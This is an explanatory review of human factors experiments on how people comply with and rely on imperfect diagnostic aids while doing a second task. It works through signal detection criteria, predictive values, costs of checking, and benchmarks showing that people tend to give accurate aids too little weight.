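# Overreliance on diagnostic aids during dual-task work: what controlled experiments show

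## Diagnostic aids, second tasks and the terms for deference

A diagnostic aid is a system that assesses the state of the world and reports the result to a person. Examples include a warning light for a failing pump and software that marks possible tumours on a scan. Such aids make mistakes, and the people who use them often have other work to do at the same time. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, run controlled experiments to find out how much people defer to aids in that situation, and whether they defer too much.

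*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) describes a typical experiment of this kind, in which undergraduates did two tasks on one screen. In the upper part, they used a joystick to hold a ball on target as it drifted towards the edge of a box. The lower part had a dial, with a bar for the thousands and a needle for the hundreds. Two boxes above the dial gave a safe value and a permitted deviation. If they showed 5500 and 800, any reading between 4700 and 6300 was safe. A reading outside the range was a system failure, and participants were supposed to press a key as quickly as possible. The experimenters made the dial hard to read so that checking it took some mental arithmetic as well as a look.

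An aid also monitors the dial. When it registers a failure, a synthesised voice says "one". Each trial lasts 30 seconds and contains at most one failure, which starts between the fifth and the twelfth second. At the end of the trial, the screen flashes green for a right response or red for a wrong one.

Most of the field's vocabulary describes one of two decisions. The first arises when the voice sounds, say eight seconds in, while the ball is sliding left. The participant can press the key at once and stay focused on the ball, or look down, work out the range, read the dial and then decide while the ball slides further. The second arises when the voice stays silent, and the participant has to decide whether silence is a good enough reason not to check the dial.

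### Four outcomes and one threshold

The dial is either within range or out of range, and the voice either gives an alert or stays silent, so there are four possible outcomes. During a failure, an alert is a hit and silence is a miss. When nothing is wrong, an alert is a false alarm and silence is a correct silence, which most papers call a correct rejection.

The scheme comes from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people or machines tell signals from noise. The theory separates an aid's sensitivity from its criterion, or threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the aid distinguishes real problems from harmless noise. The threshold is how much evidence the aid requires before it raises an alert. Designers can usually adjust the threshold. Lowering it makes the aid catch more real problems but also raise more false alarms, and raising it has the opposite effect.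 Only higher sensitivity, from better sensors or algorithms, reduces both missed problems and false alarms.

Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, compared two settings of this kind. Student pilots steered a cursor with the left hand while an alert warned them of aircraft on course to pass within three nautical miles. For the plain on-off version of the alert, the outcomes over 80 aircraft were these:

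| Outcome | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 36 | 42 |
| Misses | 10 | 4 |
| False alarms | 10 | 16 |
| Correct silences | 24 | 18 |

Both versions were right 60 times out of 80, and their sensitivity was similar (the paper gives d′ as 1.33 and 1.54). Accuracy alone doesn't show how different they are for the pilot. The first version failed to announce ten conflicts, while the second missed only four but gave six more false alarms.

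Designers tend to set the alert threshold low because they consider a missed danger worse than an unnecessary check. Whether a low threshold is the right choice depends on how much harm each error does and how common real problems are, since a larger share of alerts are false when problems are rare.

### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer named two ways an operator can respond to an aid in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Compliance is acting as the aid directs when it raises an alert, and reliance is taking no action or precaution while the aid is silent. The distinction came from earlier data reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), which suggested that users' trust in a warning system might have these two dimensions.

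The split is useful because alerts can be more or less trustworthy than silences. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) argues that compliance should depend only on how often alerts are right, and reliance only on how often silences are right. In the joystick experiment, one group had an aid that raised many false alarms but never missed a failure, so participants had good reason to check the dial after an alert and no reason to look at it during silence. Another group had an aid that missed most failures but never raised a false alarm, so it made sense for them to press the key as soon as the voice sounded and to watch the dial the rest of the time. Dixon and colleagues designed their experiment to test whether people actually keep the two responses separate in this way.

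Agreement with the aid is a poor measure of either response, because a participant who checks the dial and finds the alert correct presses the same key as one who simply obeyed. Response times help separate the two cases, since a quick key press after a true alert points to compliance, while a slow one suggests that the participant checked the dial first. To measure reliance, Wickens and Colcombe timed how long pilots took to notice conflicts that the alert had missed. A longer delay indicated that the pilot had been relying more on the aid to monitor the traffic display. Dixon and colleagues instead scored joystick tracking only in the seconds before any failure or alert, reasoning that a participant whose ball wanders while the aid is silent is probably looking at the dial.

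Wiczorek and colleagues took a more formal route, in an experiment where red or green cues accompanied blurred images and there was no second task. People have a criterion too: some say "target" on thin evidence and others hold out for more. From a person's hit rate and false-alarm rate one can compute it as

C = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal distribution. A lower C means a greater readiness to say that a target is present. The two responses are then shifts away from the person's own unaided criterion:

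Compliance = C without cues − C after an alert

Reliance = C after an all-clear − C without cues

In an invented example, a participant without cues has a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, so C = 0. After a red cue the rates rise to 90% and 60%, which gives C = −0.77 and a compliance score of 0.77. After a green cue they fall to 50% and 10%, which gives C = 0.64 and a reliance score of 0.64. A score of zero means the cue did not change the person's readiness to say "target". This method measures the absolute amount of deference, which a comparison between two aids cannot do. However, it requires trials without any aid, and it does not show whether the amount of deference is too large.

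### Too much deference and too little

Dependence is the general, neutral term for letting an aid's output determine what one does. Overreliance is dependence beyond what the aid's accuracy and the time and effort that checking takes would justify. Despite its name, it covers excess compliance as well as excess reliance in Meyer's sense. Parasuraman and Riley call it misuse in *Humans and Automation* (1997) and say that it can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse is the opposite fault, giving the aid less weight than its accuracy justifies.

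Whether a behavior counts as overreliance depends on how reliable the aid is. In the joystick experiment, one group had a perfect aid, and the experimenters told participants whether theirs was perfect. A participant in that group who never looked at the dial was behaving sensibly. A participant in the miss-prone group who did the same would have missed 32 of the 40 failures, because the aid caught only 8. A participant with the perfect aid who kept checking the dial anyway would have made no errors on the dial task, and the disuse of the aid would have shown only in the tracking score.

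Complacency, a narrower idea, means checking an automated system less than one should, so that its failures go unnoticed. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, find three elements in most definitions: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than some proper rate, and performance fails as a result. Researchers disagree about the third. Some hold that one can infer complacency only after an error. Merritt and colleagues object that this is somewhat circular, because it defines the behaviour partly by its supposed outcome. Others would instead compare the person's checking with an optimal rate. The objection seems right, since a participant who checks often enough will still miss the occasional failure, and a careless one may happen to look at the right moment. But the alternative requires researchers to work out the optimal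 rate.

Automation bias means relying on an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It can lead to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid did not report it, and commission errors, in which they follow wrong advice from the aid. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) argues that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. The two are hard to separate in omission errors. If the dial runs out of range, the voice stays silent and the participant does not press the key, the lapse could be described as complacency (checking too little) or automation bias (taking silence as evidence that nothing is wrong).

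In the joystick trial the terms correspond to the following behaviour.

| Term | What an observer would record | What else must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | The voice sounds and the participant quickly presses the key | Nothing; this may be wise |
| Reliance | The voice is silent and the participant leaves the dial alone | Nothing; this may be wise |
| Overreliance | Either of the above | The aid errs often enough, and checking is cheap enough, that a check was worth making |
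| Disuse | Constant looks at the dial, or slow and missing responses to alerts | The aid is accurate enough to deserve more weight |
| Complacency | Few looks at the dial during silence | The rate falls below what the aid's accuracy and the cost of a look call for |
| Automation bias | A response that follows the aid without a look at the dial, or against what the dial shows | The dial was there to consult |
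| Omission error | A real failure, no alert, no key press | The aid's silence contributed to the lapse |
| Commission error | A false alarm, then a key press | The alert contributed to the mistake |

The last two rows are harder to interpret because the dial is difficult to read, and people misread it even without an aid. To attribute a missed failure to the aid's silence, an experimenter needs to know how often people miss failures when they work alone, so Dixon and colleagues ran one group with no aid. Trust differs from everything in the table because it is an attitude. Merritt and colleagues point out that the pressure of other work can draw attention away from an automated system even when the operator has little trust in it.

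### What the second task adds

Without the joystick task, much of the difficulty disappears. A participant with nothing else to do can watch the dial for the full 30 seconds and give up almost nothing, so they have little reason to depend on the aid. Merritt and colleagues set many items in their questionnaire on the tendency towards complacency in busy conditions because they suspected that respondents with no reason to neglect monitoring would all claim to monitor often. In the 2010 review, too, complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

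When participants are using the joystick again, each check of the dial takes attention away from the ball. The two are about 12 degrees of visual angle apart, too far to read the dial while watching the ball closely, and reading the dial also uses working memory. Performance on the dial alone is therefore a poor guide to how well someone uses the aid. One participant may catch every failure by neglecting the ball, while another may track the ball very well because they have forgotten the dial. Both scores are needed to distinguish these participants from someone who divides attention well.

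The experimenters also have to say what counts as dividing attention well. Dixon and colleagues told participants to give both tasks equal priority and paid bonuses for performance. Wickens and Colcombe asked their pilots to give tracking slightly more weight, because in aviation flying the aircraft takes priority over navigating it. Letting the ball drift for a second to read the dial is reasonable when the tasks have equal priority, and slightly less so when tracking has more weight.

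The second task also complicates the choice of threshold. Wickens and Colcombe describe two opposing effects of a low threshold. The aid misses few events, so the operator can safely leave the monitored display alone and give more attention to the other task. But it also issues more alerts, and each one interrupts the other task if the operator stops to check it. Spoken alerts leave the eyes free for tracking, which should help both tasks, but a sudden voice can also distract the operator from tracking at a bad moment. The aid's accuracy alone is not enough to predict which effect will be larger.

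### Scripted aids and real ones

The experimenters chose in advance how often the voice in the joystick experiment would be right and wrong, without using artificial intelligence or making any serious attempt at diagnosis. Over 80 trials, half of them with a failure, the false-alarm-prone aid gave 40 hits, 32 false alarms and 8 correct silences, and the miss-prone aid gave 8 hits, 32 misses and 40 correct silences. Researchers script many of the aids in this literature in the same way, choosing an error rate that suits the question. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (2005), Wickens, Dixon and colleagues gave participants flying a simulated drone a monitor of the aircraft's systems. For two of the groups, the monitor was 60% reliable, biased towards false alerts in one and towards misses in the other.

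Scripting the aid's errors gives experimenters more control. Everyone in a group sees the same number of errors, so differences between people cannot come from chance variation in that number. Experimenters can hold accuracy fixed and vary only the kind of error, or vary the rate of one kind without affecting the other, whereas changing the threshold in a working system changes both rates. They can also fit 32 errors into about 40 minutes, while a good real aid might take months to produce as many.

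The experiments lose realism mostly because real trouble is so frequent, with a failure in every second trial or a conflict for about every second aircraft. They also give feedback with a coloured flash after each trial, whereas an operator at work may never learn that the aid was wrong. The number of false alarms is closer to working life, since Wickens and Colcombe cite air traffic control systems in which well over half of all alerts may be false.

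Experiments that use a script to scatter an aid's errors at random may make checking seem more useful than it would be with a real aid. An aid with a genuine threshold errs mostly on borderline cases, such as an aircraft that passes just outside the limit, and many of those cases are hard for the person too. Random scattering puts some errors on easy cases, where anyone who looks will catch them.

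Wickens and Colcombe concede two other departures from realism. Their tracking task was probably more visually demanding than real flying, which should discourage checking. But their traffic display was somewhat larger than some designs proposed for cockpits, which should make checking easier.

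## How much deference an aid's accuracy justifies

We can't say that a person relies too much on an aid without knowing how much reliance would have been right. To see how to work this out, suppose an operator has to judge 1,000 machines, 100 of which are faulty. An aid tests each machine first and raises an alert for 90 of the 100 faulty machines and 90 of the 900 sound ones.

| | Fault | No fault | Total |
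|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Silence | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The aid gives the right verdict on 90% of the faulty machines and 90% of the sound ones, so its maker could fairly advertise it as 90% accurate. But the operator doesn't know which machines are faulty and has only the aid's alert or silence to go on, so they need to know how often each is right. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are right, in this case 90 of 180, or 50%. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of silences that are right, 810 of 820, or 98.8%.

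The PPV is low because sound machines are so common. As Wiczorek and colleagues note, it follows by Bayes' theorem from the aid's hit rate H, its false-alarm rate F and the proportion p of cases with a fault:

PPV = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

If 500 of the 1,000 machines had faults, the same aid would give 450 true alerts and 50 false ones, and PPV and NPV would both be 90%. An alert from this aid therefore justifies much more trust in an experiment where half the trials contain a failure than in a workplace where faults are rare, and the absence of an alert justifies somewhat less.

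An operator who always obeys the aid judges 900 machines correctly, the same number as one who ignores it and calls every machine sound. If a missed fault is as bad as a false alarm, this aid's verdicts are therefore useful only when the operator has other evidence to combine them with.

### The best criterion after an alert and after silence

Suppose the operator can glance at each machine and distinguish faulty machines from sound ones with a sensitivity, d′, of 1. If half the machines are faulty and the operator has no bias toward either answer, they would judge about 69% correctly. How much evidence should they require before saying "fault"?

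Robinson and Sorkin's contingent criterion model of 1985 is the usual account. In this model, as Bartlett and McCarley explain in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (2017), the aid gives its verdict first and the operator then picks a criterion to suit, a lower one after an alert and a higher one after silence. With equal payoffs for the two kinds of answer, the best setting is

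β* = P(no fault) / P(fault)

Here β* is a ratio of likelihoods. It gives how many times likelier the operator's evidence must be with a fault than without one before "fault" becomes the better answer. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a technical supplement on this model, converts the ratio into a position on the scale of evidence:

c* = ln(β*) / d′

The unit is the standard deviation of the evidence, and zero is the unbiased point, as with the criterion C that Wiczorek and colleagues used. For the operator with a d′ of 1, the values are these:

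| What the operator knows | Chance of a fault | β* | c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the aid yet | 10% | 9 | 2.20 |
| The aid has raised an alert | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| The aid has stayed silent | 1.2% | 81 | 4.39 |

After an alert, the operator should judge by what they see, without favoring either answer. After silence, they should almost never say "fault", because overruling the aid would require evidence beyond 4.39, which only about one faulty machine in 20,000 would produce. Checking a silent machine is therefore wasted effort for this operator.

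The best operator therefore judges about 124 of the 180 alerts (69%) and 810 of the 820 silences correctly, or 934 in total. The same person working alone with the best criterion would get 901 right, and the whole gain comes from the alerts.

How much an operator should defer also depends on how well they can detect faults themselves. Never contradicting the aid is sensible for a novice, but an expert who does the same will miss faults they could have caught. With a d′ of 3, the best criterion after the aid stays silent falls to 1.46, and the operator would correctly overrule the aid on about half of the ten faults it missed.

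These numbers can serve as a benchmark for Wiczorek and colleagues' scores, which lack one. Compliance is the drop in criterion after an alert, so the ideal score for the first operator is 2.20 − 0 = 2.20. Reliance is the rise after silence, 4.39 − 2.20, which is also 2.20 when calculated from unrounded values. The two scores are equal because this aid is equally accurate with faulty and sound machines. Higher scores would mean too much deference and lower ones too little. In the experiments that Bartlett and McCarley review, people move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough.

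Researchers often prefer to compare sensitivities, and the supplement shows how to find the d′ that an ideal operator and an aid reach together. The hit rate of the pair is a weighted average over the faults the aid caught and the faults it missed:

HR* = Φ(d′/2 − c* after alert) × H + Φ(d′/2 − c* after silence) × (1 − H)

where Φ turns a distance on the normal curve into a proportion. The false-alarm rate has the same form, with −d′/2 in place of d′/2 and F in place of H. For the machines this gives a hit rate of 62%, a false-alarm rate of 3% and a joint d′ of 2.18. Oddly, the aid alone has a d′ of 2.56, although the pair makes 34 fewer mistakes. When faults are rare, an operator who aims for the most correct verdicts can end up with a lower d′, so a joint d′ below the aid's own doesn't prove that the person used the aid badly.

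When half the cases have faults, the anomaly disappears and the joint d′ is 2.58, barely above the aid's. The supplement also gives Meyer and Kuchar's approximation, √(p² + a² − 0.3pa), where p and a are the d′ values of the person and the aid. It gives 2.61 here, though it assumes that the designer chose the aid's threshold to suit the pair. By either calculation, a person this much weaker than the aid can add very little to it.

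### The price of a check

So far we have ignored the time a glance takes. In a dual-task setting, that time comes out of other work, and the operator has to decide whether to look at all. Suppose the operator can stop and inspect a machine properly, which takes five seconds and always gives the right answer. The operator loses 40 points for a wrong verdict and earns 1 point for each second spent on the other task.

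A check is worth making when

(chance that the unchecked verdict is wrong) × (cost of the error) > (seconds for the check) × (points a second from the other task)

The right-hand side, the number of points lost by checking, is 5. An operator who obeys an alert without checking loses an average of 0.5 × 40 = 20 points, so checking is worthwhile. An operator who trusts silence without checking loses an average of 10/820 × 40, or 0.49 points, which is about a tenth of the loss from checking.

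If the other task instead earns 5 points a second, the same check means giving up 25 points and is no longer worthwhile, even after an alert. No aid could make it worthwhile. When both kinds of error lose the same number of points, the operator can skip the check and choose the likelier answer, which is wrong at most half the time. Even a perfect inspection therefore saves no more than 20 points on average.

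Suppose instead that a missed fault costs 1,000 points and a false alarm still costs 40. The expected loss after silence rises to 12.2 points. If the other task earns 1 point a second, inspecting every silent machine is now worthwhile, but at 5 points a second it still isn't. Over all 1,000 machines, the points lost to errors and to time away from the other task add up as follows:

| What the operator does | 1 point a second | 5 points a second | 1 point a second, missed fault costs 1,000 | 5 points a second, missed fault costs 1,000 |
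|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the aid, never checks | 4,000 | 4,000 | 13,600 | 13,600 |
| Checks alerts only | 1,300 | 4,900 | 10,900 | 14,500 |
| Checks every machine | 5,000 | 25,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 |

The operator who never checks loses 2,700 points in the first column and does best in the second. Only the value of the other work differs between the columns. Someone who kept checking every alert when that work was worth 5 points a second would lose 900 points through disuse. Deferring more to the aid under load can therefore be sensible. An experiment in which people check less when the second task becomes more demanding does not show overreliance unless they cut their checks by more than the extra demand justified.

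Being busy doesn't always justify checking less, because demanding work is often also work where a missed fault is very serious, as in the last column. At 2 points a second instead of 5, the numbers there would again favour checking everything. The conclusion depends on these numbers, and many experiments don't give participants all of them. Participants told to treat two tasks as equally important still don't know how many seconds of good tracking would make up for a missed failure.

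The same method applies to a less thorough check. If five seconds allowed only the glance with a d′ of 1, the expected loss after an alert would fall by nearly 8 points, from 20 to about 12. The glance would still be worth giving up 5 points for, but not 25. After silence, it would save nothing if every error lost 40 points, because the operator would never act on it. If a miss lost 1,000 points instead, the best β after silence would be 81 × 40/1,000, or 3.24, which would put the criterion at 1.18. The glance would then catch about a quarter of the faults that the aid had missed.

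### Moray and Inagaki's objection

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers should not call an operator complacent unless they can say what the optimal rate of checking would have been, because checking can only be "too little" relative to that rate. They also objected that the term "complacent" blames the operator for failing to detect signals when the behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in *Complacency*, an article on accident investigation by the aviation company Aerossurance).

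The machine example supports them. In the first column of the table, the best operator checks only alerts and so misses all ten faults that the aid did not flag. An investigator who found one of those faults, and learned that the operator had not looked at the machine, might well blame complacency. But to catch all ten, the operator would have had to inspect 820 machines without alerts, losing 4,100 points to save 400. If ten missed faults are too many, the organisation needs a better aid or a quicker inspection, because a more diligent operator would only make the total worse.

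One answer to the objection is to accept it and calculate the optimum. When the operator watches a moving instrument instead of judging separate cases, the optimum is a rate of looking. Sampling theory suggests at least two looks for every cycle of the instrument's fastest movement, so if a needle can swing out and back in ten seconds, the operator should look at it at least every five. But this is only the rate needed to follow the needle. It doesn't account for the consequences of a missed reading or what else the operator could be doing.

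*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies a cost function to how people divide their attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and finds the viewing pattern that minimizes it. In data from earlier experiments, participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable had a higher-cost monitoring pattern, as would be expected if they were complacent. But their monitoring grew more efficient over time, whereas complacency should make it less efficient as people come to trust the system. The paper concludes that complacency doesn't explain the poor monitoring.

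The model also implied that the best pattern of looking was the same however reliable the automation was. This seems to conflict with *Automation reliability and decision strategy* (2018), which modelled how people might search for information and make decisions at different levels of reliability, and concluded that it makes sense to adapt one's strategy. Both can be right, because a change in reliability affects the best strategy only if it crosses the point where checking becomes worthwhile. In the machine example, where an error loses 40 points and a check loses 5, checking after silence is worthwhile only if more than one silence in eight is wrong, which means an NPV below 87.5%. Raising the NPV from 90% to 99% would therefore leave the best policy unchanged, but lowering it to 80% would change it.

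However, a calculated optimum is only as sound as the weights the researcher assigns to different outcomes. A researcher who weights missed failures heavily will judge some people complacent even though they divided their time well by their own priorities. The calculation is most convincing when the experimenter has told participants the weights and paid them accordingly.

Poor use of an aid can sometimes be detected without knowing the optimal rate of checking. People can generally ignore an aid, so if they do worse with it than without it, counting both tasks, something has gone wrong. Bartlett and McCarley note that aided performance sometimes falls below unaided performance. They also describe a slightly more demanding benchmark, the "best decides" rule, under which the person defers completely to an aid that is more sensitive than they are and otherwise ignores it. A person who performs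 worse than a better aid would alone has usually deferred too little, though the example with rare faults shows that d′ can mislead here. These comparisons require less information than calculating an optimum, but they miss moderate overreliance. An operator who obeys every alert could score thousands of points below the optimum and still do better than with no aid. The comparisons also don't work if the alerts are too intrusive to ignore.

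Merritt and colleagues define complacency as "sub-optimal monitoring", which presupposes an optimal level of monitoring. In a 2012 conference paper summarised by Aerossurance, Gemma Innes-Jones prefers to drop the label and ask how the operator perceived the risk and how much risk they were willing to tolerate. The calculation for the machines can include both. An operator may skip a worthwhile check because they think the aid misses one fault in a thousand silences when it misses twelve, or because they know the true figure but give little weight to a missed fault. An observer couldn't tell these two operators apart, but accurate information about the aid would help only the first.

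### Why compliance should follow PPV and reliance NPV

The formula for the best criterion also yields a prediction about compliance and reliance. Written in terms of the predictive values, it becomes

β* after an alert = (1 − PPV) / PPV

β* after silence = NPV / (1 − NPV)

The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct, is relevant only to whether a person should obey an alert, and the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of silences that are correct, is relevant only to whether they should trust silence. This also holds for deciding whether to check, because the expected losses from obeying an alert and from trusting silence depend on how often alerts and silences, respectively, are wrong. Wiczorek and colleagues credit this analysis to Meyer, though in their own experiment reliance on the aid's silence also varied with PPV.

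Testing the prediction takes care because most changes to an aid alter both PPV and NPV. If a designer lowers the machine aid's threshold so that it catches 95 of the 100 faults, with sensitivity unchanged, false alarms rise from 90 to about 161. PPV falls from 50% to 37%, while NPV rises from 98.8% to 99.3%. The ideal operator should now comply less and rely slightly more, so finding that both responses changed between the two thresholds would not be evidence against the prediction.

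Wiczorek and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing one predictive value at 90% and setting the other at either 75% or 95%. But this required giving the groups aids of different quality, with a d′ of 1.93 in the 75% conditions and 3.03 in the 95% conditions. A participant who ignored predictive values and just trusted the better aid more would have shown changes in both responses.

A second task can also link the two responses in a perfectly rational operator. The separation holds exactly when every second spent on the other task is worth the same, as in the machine example. In tracking, however, a ball drifts further the longer the operator looks away. An operator who has just checked several false alarms may have a ball near the edge of the box, and looking at the dial again during the next silence would then harm tracking more than usual. False alarms would therefore increase reliance.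 If an experiment finds that they reduce it, the harm to tracking from looking away is an unlikely explanation.

Finally, the prediction assumes that the operator knows both values, but one is harder to learn than the other. After 20 alerts from the machine aid, an operator who learns whether each was correct will have seen about ten false ones and will have a fair idea of the PPV. Misses are much rarer, so an operator who inspects the first 50 machines without an alert has a 54% chance of finding no fault among them, and could reasonably conclude that the aid never misses one.

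## Experiments with an aid and no second task

With no second task, someone who combined the aid's verdict well with their own judgment would do better than either they or the aid would alone. In most of the experiments below, people with a good aid do better than they do without it, but worse than they would by copying it. On average, they give the aid too little weight.

Bartlett and McCarley measured the shortfall in three experiments with a total of 113 people. Participants judged whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, when the dominant colour made up only about 52% of each image. As a cover story, they were told that they were sorting mineral samples and that the aid tested each sample's chemistry. The aid was actually a script that drew a random number for each image, from a normal distribution centred on 1.5 for orange images and −1.5 for blue ones, and labelled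 the image orange if the number was above zero. This gave the aid a d′ of 3 and an accuracy of 93%. Its errors were unrelated to how hard an image was to judge.

After practice, each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with the aid, and learned after every image whether their answer was right. The experimenters told participants that the aid was right 93% of the time, so any misuse was not due to ignorance of its accuracy. In the first and third experiments, the aid showed its verdict with a rating of the strength of the evidence, such as "Orange 2.14". In the second, it showed only the colour. In the third, participants also gained five points for each right answer and lost five for each wrong one.

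### Comparing people with rules for combining two judgments

The researchers measure a person's d′ without the aid, calculate the d′ that the person and the aid would reach together under various rules, and see which prediction is closest to the person's d′ with the aid. These rules include the best contingent criterion and "best decides", both mentioned earlier. The most efficient rule requires the aid's rating as well as its verdict. The person averages the rating with their own impression, giving more weight to the more sensitive source, and the pair reaches a d′ of √(p² + a²), where p and a are the d′ values of the person and the aid.

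The two least efficient rules apply only when the person and the aid disagree. The person then defers to the aid with a fixed probability r, however clear the image looks. This gives

joint hit rate = r × (aid's hit rate) + (1 − r) × (person's hit rate)

and the same formula holds for false alarms. In the coin-flip rule, r is 0.5. In probability matching, r equals the aid's accuracy, here 0.93.

The third column below gives the prediction for someone with an unaided d′ of 2, which is close to what the participants achieved. The last column gives each prediction's average error across the three experiments.

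| Rule | What the person does | Joint d′ if the person's d′ is 2 | Predicted minus observed d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Averages both sources of evidence, weighted by sensitivity | 3.61 | 1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Averages them equally | 3.54 | 0.92 |
| Best contingent criterion | Shifts the criterion by the ideal amount after each verdict | 3.27 | 0.69 |
| Blue only if both agree | Answers orange if either judges orange | 3.09 | 0.46 |
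| Best decides | Leaves every answer to the more sensitive of the two | 3.00 | 0.29 |
| Probability matching | Defers in 93% of disagreements | 2.90 | 0.11 |
| Coin flip | Defers in half of disagreements | 2.42 | −0.27 |

The aid raised participants' d′ by an average of 0.54 and their accuracy from about 84% to about 90%. The aid itself was about 93% accurate, so participants would have scored about three percentage points higher if they had repeated its answer every time.

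Probability matching came closest to the aided scores, but people were probably not using it. Someone using it would defer to the aid in 93% of disagreements and so contradict it very rarely, but these participants contradicted it much more often. Their average criterion was −0.54 after an orange verdict and 0.60 after a blue one, about half as far from zero as the best settings of −1.19 and 1.19. Bartlett and McCarley link this to "sluggish beta", a general tendency to adjust one's criterion too little when signal frequency or payoffs change. If they are right, some of the disuse of the aid has little to do with distrust of machines.

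The strength ratings made no detectable difference to aided performance, although participants could have used them to accept the aid's verdict when the rating was high and overrule it when the rating was low. The points didn't clearly help either. Bartlett (2018), in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, presented the aid's judgment as a raw signal level, a confidence rating, a likelihood ratio or a verbal description, and people used it inefficiently in every format. According to *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, a talk about a similar experiment, teams of a person and an aid were much less efficient than teams of two people, so the difficulty of merging two opinions can't be the whole explanation.

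The problem persists in more realistic tasks. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) describes three experiments in which people searched X-ray images of luggage for a knife, again with a 93% accurate aid. Their performance was closest to the coin-flip rule, making it worse than in the dot task, and it changed little when the experimenters varied the timing of the advice or how common knives were. In five experiments on matching faces, people using a simulated facial recognition system consistently did worse than the system alone. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues later reanalysed those data with the same kind of benchmarks in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*.

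### Better aids and harder tasks

Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, compared aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. The two more accurate aids improved people's ability to tell the signals apart, and the 60% aid did not. However, people came closer to making the best possible use of the less accurate aids. They were close to optimal with the 60% aid and fell far short with the 96% aid.

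This happens because a poor aid can improve accuracy only slightly. Suppose someone is right 84% of the time alone and makes errors unrelated to the aid's. If the two answers are equally common and have equal payoffs, the best criteria would raise this person's accuracy to 84.6% with the 60% aid, 90.7% with the 85% aid and 96.6% with the 96% aid. Someone who ignored the aid would lose about half a percentage point in the first case and more than twelve in the last. People who underweight every aid will therefore look skilled at using one that is nearly worthless.

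In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues had 127 participants do a signal detection task with and without an aid. Task difficulty and the aid's reliability varied between groups. Aided performance was below the optimum throughout, and furthest below when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. The loss of accuracy was substantial. The researchers conclude that people don't increase their dependence on an aid enough when it gets better or their own task gets harder.

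A harder task lowers the person's own d′, which makes the ideal shift in criterion larger. With a 93% accurate aid, the ideal shift is 1.32 for someone with a d′ of 2 and 2.64 for someone with a d′ of 1. If both people shift by only 0.6, the first gets 92.6% correct out of a possible 94.9%, and the second gets 83.7% out of a possible 93.3%. The loss in accuracy is about four times as large on the harder task.

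### Small shifts or outright deference

Bartlett and McCarley found that two accounts fitted their data equally well. In the first, people shift their criterion too little in response to the aid. In the second, each person settles disagreements by deferring to the aid at some fixed rate. Someone with a shifted criterion overrules the aid mainly when the image looks clear, while someone who defers at a fixed rate is as likely to overrule it on a doubtful image as on a clear one. Bartlett and McCarley preferred the first account, partly because the second fitted best when people's rates of deference were spread evenly from never to always, and they thought it unlikely that people would have no common tendency.

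Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, tested both accounts in two experiments. Participants saw numerical readings and decided whether each set came from a signal or from noise. The average readings for signal and noise differed between groups, so the task was easier for some groups than for others. The best-fitting model was a mixture in which, on each trial, a person at random either shifts the criterion by too little or just adopts the aid's answer.

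The mixture implies that the same person can give the aid too little weight on one trial and too much on the next. Adopting the aid's answer while ignoring the reading is a mistake when the reading is strong enough to outweigh it. The evidence for this switching comes from how well the models fit people's answers, and nobody observed it directly.

### When wrong advice misleads people

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, measured speed as well as accuracy. Students in Taiwan sorted shapes into circles and ellipses as quickly as they could. Some shapes were close to the boundary between the two categories and others were far from it. In separate sessions, the students worked alone, with an aid that was right 82% of the time, or with one that was right 50% of the time and so gave no information. The aid was a cartoon figure that appeared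 above the shape and suggested an answer. Its suggestions were scripted, like those of the dot-sorting aid.

The researchers summarised speed with a capacity coefficient:

C(t) = ln F(unaided) / ln F(aided)

where F is the share of responses that people have made by time t. If half of the unaided responses and 60% of the aided ones are in by 600 milliseconds, C is 1.36. A value above 1 means that the aid speeds decisions up, and a value below 1 means that it slows them down.

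When the advice was right, C did not differ reliably from 1, so the advice saved no time overall. Wrong advice on easy shapes made people slower and less accurate. Averaged over the two aids, accuracy was 8 percentage points lower after wrong advice than after right advice on hard shapes, and 4 points lower on easy ones. The accuracy gap was clear with the 82% aid but not with the 50% aid, which people seem to have largely discounted.

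Part of such a gap could arise because right advice improves accuracy. But the 82% aid raised overall accuracy on hard shapes by only about one point compared with working alone. If its gap there was 8 points, wrong advice must have lowered accuracy by between 5 and 6 points compared with no advice.

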